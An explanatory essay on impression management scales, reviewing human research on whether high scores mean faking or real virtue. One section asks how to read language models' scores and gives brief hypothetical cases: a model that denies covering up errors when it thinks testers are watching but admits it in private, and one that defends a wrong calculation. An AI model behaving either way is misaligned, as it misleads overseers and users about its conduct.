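# Impression management scores in language models: faking or trained agreeableness?

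## What impression management scales ask, and four ways to read a high score

Impression management scales, also called lie scales or social desirability scales, are short questionnaires that count how many improbable virtues a person claims, such as never swearing or never gossiping. They are often part of longer personality tests. Psychologists built them because people can easily make themselves look better than they are, and an employer or clinician who has only the answers cannot tell. A high score was a warning to be suspicious of the person's other answers.

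Researchers have since given the same scales to language models, and several models have scored high. How to interpret these scores depends partly on what a high score means in people, which psychologists disagree about. Some take it as a sign of lying, while others have come to think that a good share of high scorers really do behave well.

### Lie scales before and after Paulhus

The most popular scale of this kind grew out of a criticism of an earlier one. A. L. Edwards had built his social desirability scale from the items of a clinical test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), so many of his statements described symptoms. In *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, Crowne and Marlowe (1960) pointed out that this makes the scores of healthy college students hard to interpret. A student who denies sleeping badly earns a point for desirable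 answering whether she wants to look good or simply sleeps well.

Their remedy was to ask about conduct that the culture approves of but few people manage all the time. They took the idea from the MMPI's Lie scale and tried to make their items less extreme. Ten judges rated 50 candidate statements. Crowne and Marlowe kept the 47 on which at least nine judges agreed about the desirable answer, and a trial with 76 students left 33 that separated high scorers from low ones. Answering "true" earns a point on 18 of these, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone", and answering "false" earns a point on the other 15, such as "I like to gossip at times". This mixture prevents a person who answers "true" to everything from getting a high score.

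In a sample of 120 students, the average score was 13.72 out of 33, which means students gave the virtuous answer on about two in five items. The average alone doesn't show whether students routinely describe themselves too favorably or whether these virtues are more common than the scale's design assumes.

Crowne and Marlowe wanted their scale to do more than detect lying. In a short recollection for *This Week's Citation Classic*, Crowne (1983) explained that they believed people describe themselves favourably to win approval, and that they wanted the score to predict approval-seeking outside the test. By his account, high scorers were indeed more conforming, more cautious and easier to persuade. The idea that such scores reflect lasting character, including how a person behaves outside the test, is therefore as old as the most popular of the scales.

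Psychologists went on to develop many such scales, which correlated poorly with one another. According to Stöber, Dette and Musch (2002), *Comparing Continuous and Dichotomous Scoring of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding*, Delroy Paulhus resolved this in 1984 by showing that the scales fell along two dimensions. He named them self-deceptive enhancement, an overly favourable view of oneself that the respondent believes, and impression management, in which the respondent knowingly distorts answers to look good to others. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad (2023), *Impression management in daily life*, give an example of each. "My first impressions of people usually turn out to be right" belongs to self-deceptive enhancement, because a person can sincerely believe this and be wrong. "I never swear" belongs to impression management, presumably because most people know whether they swear.

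Paulhus put both into one questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR), with 20 items for each. He mentions on his web page for users of the questionnaire, *The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding*, that its publisher also calls it the Paulhus Deception Scales, a name that strongly implies a high score indicates deception.

However, the distinction between knowing and unknowing flattery has not held up well. Paulhus later reinterpreted the two scales by their content. According to *Comparing Continuous and Dichotomous Scoring of Social Desirability Scales* (Schnapp, Eggert and Suhr, 2017), his revision treats high self-deceptive enhancement as claiming "superhero-like" abilities, high impression management as claiming "saint-like" goodness, and both as tendencies to deceive oneself. *Social Desirability and Self-Reports* (Dodaj, 2012) tested a later four-scale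 version on 200 students in Mostar, who filled it in once honestly, once as an ideal applicant for a manager's job and once as an ideal applicant for a teacher's job. The results partly supported the division between superhero and saint but gave no support to the division between conscious and unconscious distortion. A high impression management score therefore does not by itself establish that anyone meant to deceive, despite the scale's name.

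### How the BIDR turns answers into a score

The impression management scale of the BIDR has 20 statements, which the respondent rates from 1 ("not true") to 7 ("very true"). Ten claim a virtue, for example "When I hear people talking privately, I avoid listening". The other ten admit a fault, for example "I sometimes drive faster than the speed limit". These ten are reverse-keyed, meaning that the scorer subtracts the answer from 8, so a firm denial changes from 1 to 7. Under Paulhus's rule, only a resulting 6 or 7 earns a point, so totals run from 0 to 20.

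Here are the answers of an invented respondent, Anna, with the two sample items first in their rows.

| Items | Anna's answers | After reversing | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that claim a virtue | 7 6 6 5 7 4 6 3 5 6 | no change | 6 |
| Ten that admit a fault | 1 2 2 4 1 3 5 2 6 1 | 7 6 6 4 7 5 3 6 2 7 | 6 |

Anna scores 12 out of 20. She says she avoids overhearing private conversations and never speeds, but she also admits a fault or two (the raw 5 and 6 in the second row).

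Paulhus counted only extreme answers so that a high score would require exaggerated answers to items that are already flattering. Stöber and colleagues prefer to sum all the answers, which gives Anna 108 out of a possible 140, or 5.4 per item. A second invented respondent, Ben, illustrates one of their objections to Paulhus's rule. He leans mildly towards virtue throughout, scoring 5 on every item after reversing. His sum is 100, not far below Anna's, but his count of extreme answers is zero. Part of the gap between Anna's count of 12 and Ben's 0 may therefore come from a willingness to use the ends of a scale, which has nothing to do with virtue or lying. In each of Stöber and colleagues' three German samples, the impression management items were also more consistent with one another under summing than under counting.

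Uziel and Schmidt-Barad tested 154 students, most of them women, who averaged 4.37 per item with a standard deviation of 0.86. Anna would score a little more than one standard deviation above their average. A model's score can be compared with a human average only if the same scoring rule produced both numbers.

### From a high score to a suspicion of lying

The argument for suspecting Anna's 12 is that the items describe conduct people approve of but seldom achieve. Few respondents can truthfully claim much of it, so anyone who claims a lot of it is probably lying. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) sets out this argument and then questions it.

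Lying does raise the score. Stöber and colleagues gave the BIDR twice to 55 students at two schools in Duisburg. The second time, they asked 28 of the students to imagine something like a job application and make as good an impression as possible. Those students' summed impression management scores rose by an average of 31 points on a scale from 20 to 140. Their self-deceptive enhancement scores also rose, by 14 points, which is a problem for a scale that is supposed to measure sincere error.

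That experiment shows how lying affects scores, but a psychologist reading Anna's answers has to infer from her score whether she lied. That inference also depends on how many people fake and how many really behave as the items describe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people out of 1,000 score high by answering honestly. In a job application, 200 of the others fake and also score high, so 200 of the 250 high scorers, or 80 per cent, are fakers. In an anonymous survey, perhaps only 10 people fake, so fakers make up 10 of the 60 high scorers, or about 17 per cent. The same score is good reason to suspect faking in the job application but little reason in the survey, because the two situations differ in demand, meaning the pressure they put on respondents to look good.

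Psychologists debate this as a question of style and substance. Substance is the part of a score that reflects how the respondent behaves, and style is the part that reflects their way of answering, whatever their behaviour. Faking is one of several sources of style. It means giving a favourable answer that departs from one's own belief or behaviour because of who will see it. Style can also have innocent sources, such as Anna's readiness to tick a 7 where Ben ticks a 5.

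The best-known criticism of the style account is Uziel's (2010) *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales*, which judged impression management scales against six criteria and concluded that they are unsatisfactory measures of response style. Hiring research offers one test. If the scores captured distortion, using them to correct applicants' personality scores should make those scores better predictors of job performance. Dodaj cites a meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss in which the correction brought no improvement. However, the correction would also fail if the ability to fake were itself useful at work, a possibility raised in a review by Peterson and Griffith that Dodaj also cites. This weakens the finding as evidence against the style account.

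Uziel proposed that the scales measure what he calls interpersonally oriented self-control, an ability to restrain oneself that shows mainly around other people. Thirteen years later, Uziel and Schmidt-Barad looked for it in daily life. They texted 154 students three times a day for ten days, asking whether they were alone or with others and how much self-control they had at that moment. Students with high impression management scores reported more self-control in company than alone, while students with low scores reported about the same in both. The difference was small, roughly a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and every measure in the study is a self-report. Still, people who habitually flatter themselves would be more likely to give high ratings everywhere than ratings that rise in company. Other researchers have proposed that the scales measure different traits, among them honesty-humility,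 the trait of being sincere, fair, modest and not greedy.

An employer who accepts the style account should discount the rest of Anna's questionnaire, while one who accepts the substance account should trust it, perhaps more than most people's. Lanz and colleagues stress that the same responses support both conclusions, since the scale cannot distinguish an honest person who has these virtues from a dishonest one who pretends to have them.

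### Four readings when the respondent is a language model

Unlike a human respondent, a language model has been trained in two stages before it answers the questionnaire. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled manner. Given the opening of a thief's diary, for example, it writes more of the diary. In post-training, the developers use example answers, and feedback from people or other AI systems, to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions in a fairly consistent voice. They generally favour answers that are polite, helpful and honest, which are close to the qualities that an impression management scale counts.

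This undermines the argument from rarity. The share of people who never swear is no guide to how often a trained assistant swears, so a model's high score is not automatically suspect in the way a person's is. There are at least four ways to read it.

- The score may reflect a trained disposition that the model reports correctly, where a disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including when no questionnaire is in play. An example would be a model that rates "I never swear" at 7 and in fact almost never swears, even at users who swear first.

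- It may reflect a trained self-description, a learned habit of describing oneself as good that has no tie to matching behaviour and hides nothing on purpose. Such a model would tell any questioner that it always admits its mistakes, and would then defend a wrong calculation when a user challenged it.

- The model may be faking, which requires that its favourable answer depart from its own belief or behaviour because of who will see it. An example would be a model that denies ever covering up an error when the questions seem to come from its developer's testers, and owns up to doing so when the conversation seems private.

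- Or the items may not fit a model, so that its answers carry little information about its character. A model can truthfully answer 1 to "I sometimes drive faster than the speed limit", because it has never driven a car, and the scoring rule then turns the 1 into a 7 and awards a point for virtue.

Only the faking reading involves deceit. It also assumes the most about the model, which would need to represent its audience and hide something from it. The self-description reading assumes much less. It is close to what Paulhus meant by self-deceptive enhancement, except that his term presupposes a respondent who believes the flattering picture and has some self-esteem to protect. It is unclear whether a model believes anything about itself in that sense, and it could learn to talk this way without such beliefs.

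The distinction between style and substance fits these possibilities only roughly. A correctly reported disposition is substance, and both faking and an empty self-description are style. The speeding item is harder to place, since the answer is true and the mistake is to count it as a virtue. Uziel's proposal complicates the distinction further, because a person who has more self-control around others, and says so, is not lying. Nor would a model be lying if it behaved better in front of an audience and described itself accurately. Faking requires the answer to differ from the facts, and a change of behaviour in front of an audience is not enough to show that it does.

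More than one reading can apply to the same questionnaire. A model that scores 18 out of 20 might get some of those points because it really does avoid swearing, others because it makes a stock claim about admitting mistakes, and one from an item about driving, because it has no car.

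## Human evidence from people who know the respondent

Anna could give the same questionnaire answers whether she was being honest or lying, so a psychologist needs other evidence to tell which, such as a report from someone who knows her. If Anna claims that she never swears, her flatmate probably knows whether that is true, and has no job that depends on the answer.

Researchers usually collect this evidence by having a person and someone who knows them, such as a flatmate, fill in the same questionnaire about that person. They then correlate the self-ratings with the ratings by others across many pairs and call the result self-other agreement. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means a person's self-rating doesn't help predict the other person's rating.

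If high scores came from faking alone, high scorers would behave no better than anyone else, their friends would describe them no more favourably, and agreement between respondents' and friends' descriptions would be about zero. Agreement well above zero means that something influences both descriptions. Since the friend does not share the respondent's wish to look good, the most likely influence is how the respondent behaves.

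Retesting respondents is no substitute for asking people who know them. Perinelli (2026), in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*, followed 2,648 members of a Dutch survey panel through six yearly questionnaires. People largely kept their rank on a ten-item social desirability scale, and their scores correlated with their self-ratings on the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality research uses. Perinelli takes this as support for the view that the scale measures a trait. But a lifelong habit of flattering oneself would also persist from year to year and affect the Big Five answers.

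### How far friends confirm the scores

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, made early use of spouses as outside judges to test the practice of correcting self-reports for social desirability. They compared the self-reports of 215 people aged 27 to 89 with ratings by their husbands and wives. If a lie scale measures only self-flattery, the correction should bring people's self-reports closer to their spouses' ratings, but it didn't. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016), looking back on this study and others like it, noted that agreement often dropped considerably after the correction. A drop makes sense if the lie scale also measures good conduct, because the correction then removes part of what the couple agreed on.

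A more direct check is to compare both people's answers to the lie scale itself. *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales* (de Vries, Zettler and Hilbig, 2014) did this with the BIDR in a study of 1,106 students and well-acquainted others (friends, relatives or partners). Agreement was .45 for impression management and .34 for self-deceptive enhancement.

If the student's and the friend's scores reflect the same conduct equally well, and nothing else links them, the correlation of .45 means that 45 per cent of the variation in impression management scores comes from conduct both people are describing. The other 55 per cent could come from exaggeration, careless answers or things about the student that the friend never sees. Squaring the correlation gives about a fifth, which is the share of one score's variation that the other score predicts.

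De Vries and colleagues also looked at which traits go with impression management, using the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility to a version of the usual five traits. Honesty-humility was by far the most important predictor, though conscientiousness and agreeableness also went with higher scores. Self-deceptive enhancement went with extraversion, conscientiousness and low emotionality. In a subsample of 465 students, neither impression management nor honesty-humility was related to grades, so what they share is probably not studiousness.

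Students who lie could claim to be honest on both questionnaires, and the two would then correlate because of the lying. However, the same traits were also the main predictors in the ratings by acquaintances, which the student's own motives don't affect. This only partly resolves the problem, because a friend who admires a student may rate her too highly on both honesty and the lie scale, and the two questionnaires ask about similar things.

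Two of the four studies that Uziel (2014) reported in *Impression Management ("Lie") Scales Are Associated With Interpersonally Oriented Self-Control, Not Other-Deception* also used pairs. In one, with 70 pairs, self-ratings and ratings by others agreed strongly for impression management but not for self-deceptive enhancement. In the other, with 95 pairs, people who scored high on either scale tended to describe themselves as self-controlled, but informants firmly confirmed this only for those high in impression management.

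The remaining two studies, which used self-reports, show why the informants matter. Among 182 people, self-control was central to how high scorers on both scales saw themselves, so their own accounts would not have distinguished the two groups. The other study asked 99 people, without anonymity, to describe their actual and ideal selves. People who describe themselves as already close to their ideal are probably boasting. Impression management was associated with relative humility, and self-deceptive enhancement with boasting. This fits poorly with the faking account, because a habitual faker has most reason to boast when not anonymous.

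Uziel's results on self-deceptive enhancement may be consistent with those of de Vries and colleagues, despite the apparent difference. With 70 pairs, chance commonly shifts a correlation by .1 or more, so a true value of .34 could easily look weak. In both studies, agreement with friends was higher for impression management than for self-deceptive enhancement. The scales' names suggest the opposite, and psychologists designed the impression management scale to catch deliberate lying.

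### What friends see is behaviour in company

High scorers in the text-message study reported slightly more self-control when they were with other people than when they were alone, as Uziel's account of the scales predicts. To test whether this was specific to impression management, Uziel and Schmidt-Barad ran the same analysis on three other traits, using 4,264 momentary reports in all. The table shows the difference in momentary self-control, on a five-point scale, associated with each extra point on the trait.

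| Trait | Alone | In company |
|---|---|---|
| Impression management | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Self-deceptive enhancement | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Trait self-control | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Agreeableness | 0.42 | 0.44 |

People high in the other three traits reported more self-control wherever they were. The gap between the columns was statistically significant only for impression management (p = .02).

Uziel and Schmidt-Barad's conclusion that responding to company is unique to impression management seems a little strong. Their 95 per cent interval for the impression management gap runs from 0.01 to 0.10. The intervals for the other three traits include zero but all extend to at least 0.07, so those traits could have a gap of similar size. The study gives modest evidence that high scorers respond to company and weaker evidence that other people don't.

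If high scorers restrain themselves most when someone else is present, a friend's rating mostly reflects how they behave in company. Anna's flatmate can truthfully confirm that Anna doesn't swear, even if Anna swears freely at her laptop once the flatmate has gone out. Their agreement supports a claim about Anna's conduct in company, but her item, "I never swear", also covers what she does alone.

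In the same sample, impression management correlated only .30 with agreeableness. A person can be careful about her behaviour without being especially warm, so a high score is at most a weak sign of an agreeable character.

### Splitting a score into trait and method variance

A single correlation between self-ratings and a friend's ratings shows how much the two have in common, but not how much of the remaining variation in self-ratings is self-flattery. Researchers can estimate that by having several people rate several traits, because self-flattery tends to raise all of a person's self-ratings together, while a real trait affects everyone's ratings of that trait.

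Connelly and Chang (2016), in *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*, applied this idea to results pooled from many studies. They asked why social desirability scales had generally failed to make personality tests more valid. Distorted answers might do little harm, the scales might be bad at detecting distortion, or they might measure distortion and real personality together.

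The usual model for this kind of data treats each rating as a sum:

rating = (a × trait) + (b × method) + remainder

The trait is what different raters of the same person have in common. The method part is whatever affects all of one rater's answers, such as a rosy view or a tendency to choose high ratings. The remainder covers everything else, including careless answers. If all the variables have a variance of 1 and the three parts are uncorrelated, a² is the share of the rating's variance due to the trait and b² is the share due to method.

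Three kinds of correlation are enough to find a and b. The figures below are invented, and I assume that self-ratings and friends' ratings have the same a and b for both traits. The true correlation between the two traits is c.

| Ratings compared | Formula | Invented correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Own and friend's rating of conscientiousness | a² | .49 |
| Own ratings of conscientiousness and agreeableness | a²c + b² | .35 |
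| Own conscientiousness, friend's rating of agreeableness | a²c | .10 |

The top row gives a² = .49, so a = .7. Subtracting the bottom row from the middle one gives b² = .25, so b = .5. The trait therefore accounts for 49 per cent of the variance in self-ratings and the method for 25 per cent, leaving 26 per cent for everything else.

Suppose a lie scale correlates .28 with a friend's rating of the respondent's conscientiousness and .43 with the respondent's own rating. The friend's rating has only the trait in common with the respondent's answers and correlates .7 with it, so the lie scale must correlate .28 / .7 = .40 with the trait. The trait explains .7 × .40 = .28 of the lie scale's correlation with the respondent's own rating. The other .15 has to come through method, the respondent's general way of answering, so the lie scale correlates .15 / .5 = .30 with method. Conscientiousness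 therefore accounts for 16 per cent of the lie scale's variance, and method for 9 per cent.

Connelly and Chang found that social desirability scales pick up part of the method variance in self-reports, but that conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness influence scores on these scales more strongly. They also found that people with more method variance in their self-reports tended to perform worse, so distorted answers hide part of the true link between personality and performance.

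Why, then, doesn't correcting for a lie scale help? The invented figures can be taken a step further. Suppose conscientiousness correlates .25 with performance and method correlates −.10 with it. The self-rating then correlates (.7 × .25) − (.5 × .10) = .125 with performance. The lie scale correlates (.40 × .25) − (.30 × .10) = .07 with performance. The standard correction (a partial correlation) removes the lie scale's influence from both:

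(.125 − .43 × .07) / √((1 − .43²)(1 − .07²)) ≈ .105

The correction makes the self-rating a slightly worse predictor. If the psychologist could correct for method alone, the same formula would raise the correlation from .125 to about .20. The lie scale does detect distortion, but correcting for it removes more of the useful part of the rating than of the harmful part. This fits the hiring research that Dodaj cites, in which the correction brought no improvement.

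"Method variance" is a slightly misleading name, because it also covers anything that only the self-rater knows. Anna knows whether she reads other people's letters, and her flatmate may not. Neuroscience News' *New Personality Model Sets Up How We See Ourselves* describes how Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly later built this into a model that separates the trait people agree on from a person's private identity and public reputation. Some of what looks like Anna's style could be true information about her. But method variance goes with poorer performance, which suggests that much of it is distortion, as it's hard to see why hidden virtues would make people perform worse.

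### Friends who flatter and friends who were fooled

All of this depends on the friend's errors being unrelated to the respondent's, which Lanz and colleagues doubt. They point out that Connelly and Chang's analysis covers only the BIDR and relies entirely on questionnaires. Informants are usually close to the person they rate and want to present that person well, so the self-rating and the friend's rating may both be too favorable.

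Friends do flatter the people they rate. In *Descriptive consistency and social desirability in self- and peer reports*, Borkenau and Ostendorf (1989) had 300 people rate themselves and had three peers rate each of them, using sets of four words such as "firm", "severe", "lenient" and "lax". "Firm" and "lenient" both sound good but describe opposite behaviour. People often ticked both favourable words in a set, for their peers as well as for themselves, which suggests they were responding at least partly to how pleasant the words are.

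But flattery alone does not raise agreement. If every friend added five points out of kindness, the correlation between self-ratings and friends' ratings would stay the same. Flattery raises it only when the people who flatter themselves more also tend to have friends who flatter them more. This could happen if couples share a rosy view of each other, or if a confident person persuades her friends of her merits. Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) worked out an algebraic model of ratings in which raters can agree closely even when the items reflect no real characteristic of the person.

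A generally rosy view of Anna, shared by her and her friend, would raise all their ratings of her. It would also raise the correlation between her own conscientiousness rating and the friend's agreeableness rating, which is only .10 in the invented example. Unless the two traits are in fact negatively correlated, shared flattery can therefore account for at most .10 of the .49 on which Anna and her friend agree. *The Nature and Structure of Correlations Among Big Five Ratings* (Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, 2009) reports four analyses of real ratings, which found that halo, a generally favourable bias, was mainly unique to each rater, so a friend's bias is mostly not shared with the person being rated.

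This argument doesn't cover a mistake about a single trait. Anna may have convinced both herself and her flatmate that she is scrupulously honest, without either of them overrating her in other ways. Lanz and colleagues note that informants may judge honesty less accurately than other traits, and de Vries and colleagues found that honesty is central to impression management. Poor judgement alone would lower agreement between Anna and her friends, since guessing adds noise. But if her friends rely on what she has told them about herself, they could agree with her even when she is wrong.

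According to Uziel and Schmidt-Barad, people who score high on impression management often don't make a good first impression, and others come to appreciate their qualities gradually, over a long acquaintance. Someone who could fake well enough to fool her friends would probably make a good first impression too, so this pattern fits quiet good conduct better than charm.

Coworkers have less reason than friends to be kind, but they may also know the respondent less well, having never seen them at home. If coworkers agree less with the respondent's self-rating, either difference could be the cause. A study would need to measure how well each informant knows the respondent and how much the informant likes the respondent. A similar problem arises when people rate a language model, since they may have seen little of it beyond its polite replies to them.

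Informants' general goodwill towards a person probably affects their answers less when they are asked about specific bad behaviour. They are more likely to remember someone slamming a door than to know whether that person is "sincere". *Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (2025) compares people's BIDR scores with informants' reports of how aggressive those people were. Impression management was strongly associated with the informants' reports, and the study was anonymous, so nobody had much reason to pretend. A friend may still play down a slammed door out of loyalty, a problem that cheating tasks avoid by recording what people do.

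Strangers tend to be more suspicious of high scorers than friends are. *What is honesty* (2019) reports that laypeople interpret high lie scale scores as a sign of dishonesty, and treats this as evidence that the scales capture dishonesty. But a stranger, like the psychologist, can judge Anna only by how improbable her claims are. Her flatmate has also seen how she behaves, and in the studies of pairs, people who know the respondent tend to support a high score.

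## Human evidence from cheating tasks and economic games

Some of what Anna's flatmate knows about her comes only from Anna. Researchers can avoid relying on anyone's word by giving people a real chance to cheat, or to keep money for themselves, and recording what they do. This is a stricter test than a friend's rating because people have to give up money to look good.

High scorers on impression management scales should cheat more and share less than other people if they are liars, and do the opposite if they are as virtuous as they claim. They might instead exaggerate on questionnaires for reasons unrelated to how they handle money or treat others, such as a readiness to give high ratings. They would then cheat and share about as much as everyone else.

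### Counting cheats without catching anyone

People are unlikely to cheat while a researcher watches. *Who lies?* (Thielmann et al., 2018) describes a common way around this. Participants toss a coin or roll a die in private and report the result, knowing that a particular result earns money. Those who lose can claim to have won. The researcher can't tell who lied, because anyone who claims the prize may have been lucky, but does know how many people should have won by chance.

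Suppose a share d of the participants would claim the prize whatever the coin or die showed, and everyone else reports honestly. If the chance of winning is p, then

share who claim the prize = d + (1 − d) × p

and therefore

d = (share who claim the prize − p) / (1 − p)

Müller and Moshagen (2019) ran a task of this kind with 460 people, who each had a 25 per cent chance of winning €5. Heck and colleagues reanalysed the data and reported that 35.9 per cent, or about 165 people, claimed the prize. Chance alone would produce about 115 winners, so about 50 of the roughly 345 people who lost probably lied. That puts d at about 50 / 345, or 14.5 per cent.

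Heck and colleagues combined 16 such studies, with 4,855 participants, and estimated that about 26 per cent of people were willing to lie. The share depended strongly on self-rated honesty-humility. It was about 38 per cent among people one standard deviation below the average and about 15 per cent among people one above. The link was no weaker in studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task, which suggests that people weren't behaving honestly just to be consistent with what they had recently said about themselves.

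So people's own claims to be honest were informative, at least when they had little to gain from making them. This matters for impression management scales because honesty-humility is the trait that best predicts high scores on them. In the studies that measured the Big Five, agreeable people cheated less, but knowing someone's agreeableness did not improve predictions of cheating once the researchers knew their honesty-humility. If people who score high on these scales cheat less, honesty-humility is therefore a better explanation than agreeableness.

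### High scorers cheat less

Zettler, Hilbig and colleagues (2015) tested the impression management scale of the BIDR in *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* Participants filled it in under low demand, so they had little reason to make themselves look good, and also took part in an anonymous cheating task with real money. Low scorers cheated more than high scorers, the opposite of what one would expect if high scores indicated lying.

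The link may be stronger than the original analysis suggested. Heck and colleagues list this study among those that used a standard method which ignores the luck in the task. It counts everyone who claims the prize, including honest winners, which makes the groups look more alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of low scorers and 10 per cent of high scorers are willing to lie, and that the chance of winning is 25 per cent. Then 47.5 per cent of low scorers and 32.5 per cent of high scorers would claim the prize. Low scorers would be three times as likely to be willing to lie, but less than one and a half times as likely to claim the prize.

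This result also bears on how high scorers behave when they are alone, which friends' ratings couldn't show. Uziel's theory is that high scorers control themselves mainly around other people. But in the cheating task they behaved better than low scorers even though nobody could find them out, so some of their good conduct seems to persist without an audience. It is hard to be sure, because taking part in a study may not feel like being alone. Heck and colleagues suggest that anxious people may behave in these tasks as if someone could punish them.

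In *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, Bartoš examined 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that few of the findings would replicate and that many studies were missing from the published record. One cheating study is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Müller and Moshagen provide some reassurance, because high scorers on impression management also cheated less in their task, although Moshagen worked on both studies.

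Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad cite research finding that people with high impression management scores were more likely to get married and stay married, and had fewer problems with drugs and alcohol. A long marriage is harder to fake than a self-report about drinking. However, self-control explains these outcomes at least as well as honesty does, so they do little to show which trait the scale measures.

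### Promising more than they give

Müller and Moshagen's second test gave a less flattering result. Participants played the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another person, who has no say. They played once with real money and once with imaginary money. Lanz and colleagues, who summarise the study, report that the gap between a person's choices in the two games was related to their impression management score. They interpret this as a sign of self-presentation, since generosity costs nothing when the money is imaginary.

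Suppose Anna says she would give away €5 of a hypothetical €10 but gives only €3 of a real €10, while Ben gives €3 both times. Anna may have wanted to impress the researchers, or she may have sincerely misjudged her own generosity. Yet if she is typical of people who score high on impression management, she is also less likely than Ben to lie about a die roll.

These findings are compatible, because an honest person can keep all the money in a dictator game with a clear conscience, without breaking a rule or telling a lie. But they mean that the same scale can be associated with true virtue in one task and with flattering self-presentation in another, even in the same group of people.

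### Forty-one samples of people playing games

Lanz and colleagues tested the link with generosity on a much larger scale. They collected 41 samples, totaling 8,980 adults who had completed a social desirability scale and played at least one of six economic games. The dictator game was the most common. Others included the trust game, in which a player decides whether to hand money to a stranger who may return some of it, and the public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pot.

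If the scales measure exaggeration, high scorers should say they are better than they are and then behave selfishly, so scores should correlate negatively with generosity. If the scales measure virtue, the correlation should be positive. The combined correlation was .04 (95 per cent confidence interval .01 to .07), which is positive but so small that it hardly matters. With a correlation of .04, about 51 of every 100 high scorers would be in the more generous half of people.

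Correlations in individual samples ranged from −.20 to .42, and both extremes came from samples of fewer than 100 people, where chance has a large effect. Six samples, totaling 2,429 people, had separate results for the two parts of the BIDR.

| Scores compared with generosity | Correlation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All social desirability scales, 41 samples | .04 | .01 to .07 |
| Impression management, 6 samples | .07 | .02 to .12 |
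| Self-deceptive enhancement, 6 samples | .03 | −.03 to .09 |

The correlation was .07 in games with imaginary money and .02 in games with real money, which fits the idea that high scorers are partly presenting themselves well. This comparison is a little shaky because Lanz and colleagues' analysis counts nine samples with imaginary money, while their list of studies marks fifteen. When people played online for real money, so that generosity was both costly and fairly anonymous, the correlation was almost exactly zero. It should have been negative if high scorers were selfish people pretending to be good.

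Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales probably measure a mixture of style and substance, with the two cancelling out. That is plausible, but the correlation would also be near zero if people's exaggeration had nothing to do with their conduct. They think it highly unlikely that the scores and generosity are simply unrelated, because giving to others is socially desirable and some items on the scales are about treating people well. However, their example from the BIDR, "I never take things that don't belong to me", is about theft, which is closer to what a cheating task measures than to what a dictator game measures. Refusing to steal is a different virtue from giving money away, and most of the impression management items are about the former kind. The games are therefore better evidence that high scorers aren't especially generous than that they aren't especially honest.

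This also helps to explain why the scores agree much better with friends' ratings than with behavior in the games. The friends' agreement of .45 suggests a correlation of √.45, or about .67, between the score and the conduct that both people see. Suppose that this conduct correlates .10 with the amount a person gives in a single game. The figure is invented but not absurdly low, since one decision about a few euros for a stranger is a weak measure of how a person behaves at home. The expected correlation between score and game is then .67 × .10, or about .07, which is what Lanz and colleagues found for impression management. Both results can be accurate if most of what friends see has little to do with giving money to strangers.

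Whatever the explanation, Lanz and colleagues advise researchers and employers to stop using the scales. An employer who treats a high score as a sign of faking would expect the applicant to behave worse than she says, and one who treats it as a sign of virtue would expect her to be noticeably kinder than other applicants. The results of the games support neither expectation. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2022), in *Why it is impossible to give the right response with social desirability scales*, add that the scales are unfair to the applicant, because the recruiter takes her for a liar if she agrees that she never covers up her mistakes, and she admits to covering them up if she disagrees.

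They recommend measuring honesty or self-control with questionnaires designed for the purpose. For sensitive questions, such as drug use, they mention a method that works much like the private coin toss. Each respondent uses a random device, such as a die that only they can see, to determine whether to answer truthfully or give a fixed answer whatever the truth. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession, but a researcher who knows the odds can estimate how many people have done the thing in question. The method needs very large samples and gives no information about any one person, so an employer can't use it to assess someone.

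### What pressure does to the scores

Most people in these studies had no job or verdict at stake, unlike people in the real settings where psychologists have used lie scales. *Testing the Level of Social Desirability During Job Interview on White-Collar Profession* uses a Czech version of the BIDR to compare real job applicants with people who were not applying. Candidates for legal professions averaged 96 on impression management and police candidates averaged 94, while a control group matched to the legal candidates averaged 71. People who apply to be lawyers or police officers may be more law-abiding than average, but that can't be the whole explanation, because students in the same research also scored higher when they answered as if at a job interview than when the same students answered honestly.

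If the scores follow a bell curve, about 72 per cent of the legal candidates and 23 per cent of the controls would score above a cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages. The scale therefore responds clearly to pressure on a whole group, but an employer who used this cut-off to reject individual applicants would lose most of them, including any truthful ones who scored above it.

Researchers also test the scales by telling some participants to fake and then checking whether the scale identifies them. The results conflict. Lanz and colleagues cite studies in which the Marlowe-Crowne scale detected faking better than the BIDR did, and another in which only the BIDR detected it. Zickar and Drasgow compared a social desirability scale with a statistical method that looks for answer patterns an honest person would be unlikely to give. When they allowed only a few honest people to be wrongly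 flagged, the statistical method caught more fakers. The scale did slightly better only when they allowed more false alarms, which is a problem for employers who want to avoid accusing honest applicants.

These experiments show whether a scale can tell instructed fakers from honest respondents, but not whether the people who score high when answering normally are the ones who would choose to fake. Röhner, Thoss and Uziel (2023), in *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, come a little closer to that question. They reanalysed data from 260 people who had faked their answers to an extraversion questionnaire, and trained machine learning models to predict each person's impression management score from the way they faked. With one exception, the models could not predict these scores, but they could predict self-monitoring, the tendency to adapt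 one's behaviour to the situation.

If the impression management scale identified practised fakers, we might expect their faking to look different from other people's. The study is modest evidence on this question because extraversion has little to do with the saintly conduct that the scale asks about, and because the researchers told everyone to fake, so it can't show who would have faked unprompted. Röhner and colleagues also cite direct tests in which impression management scores were unrelated to faking.

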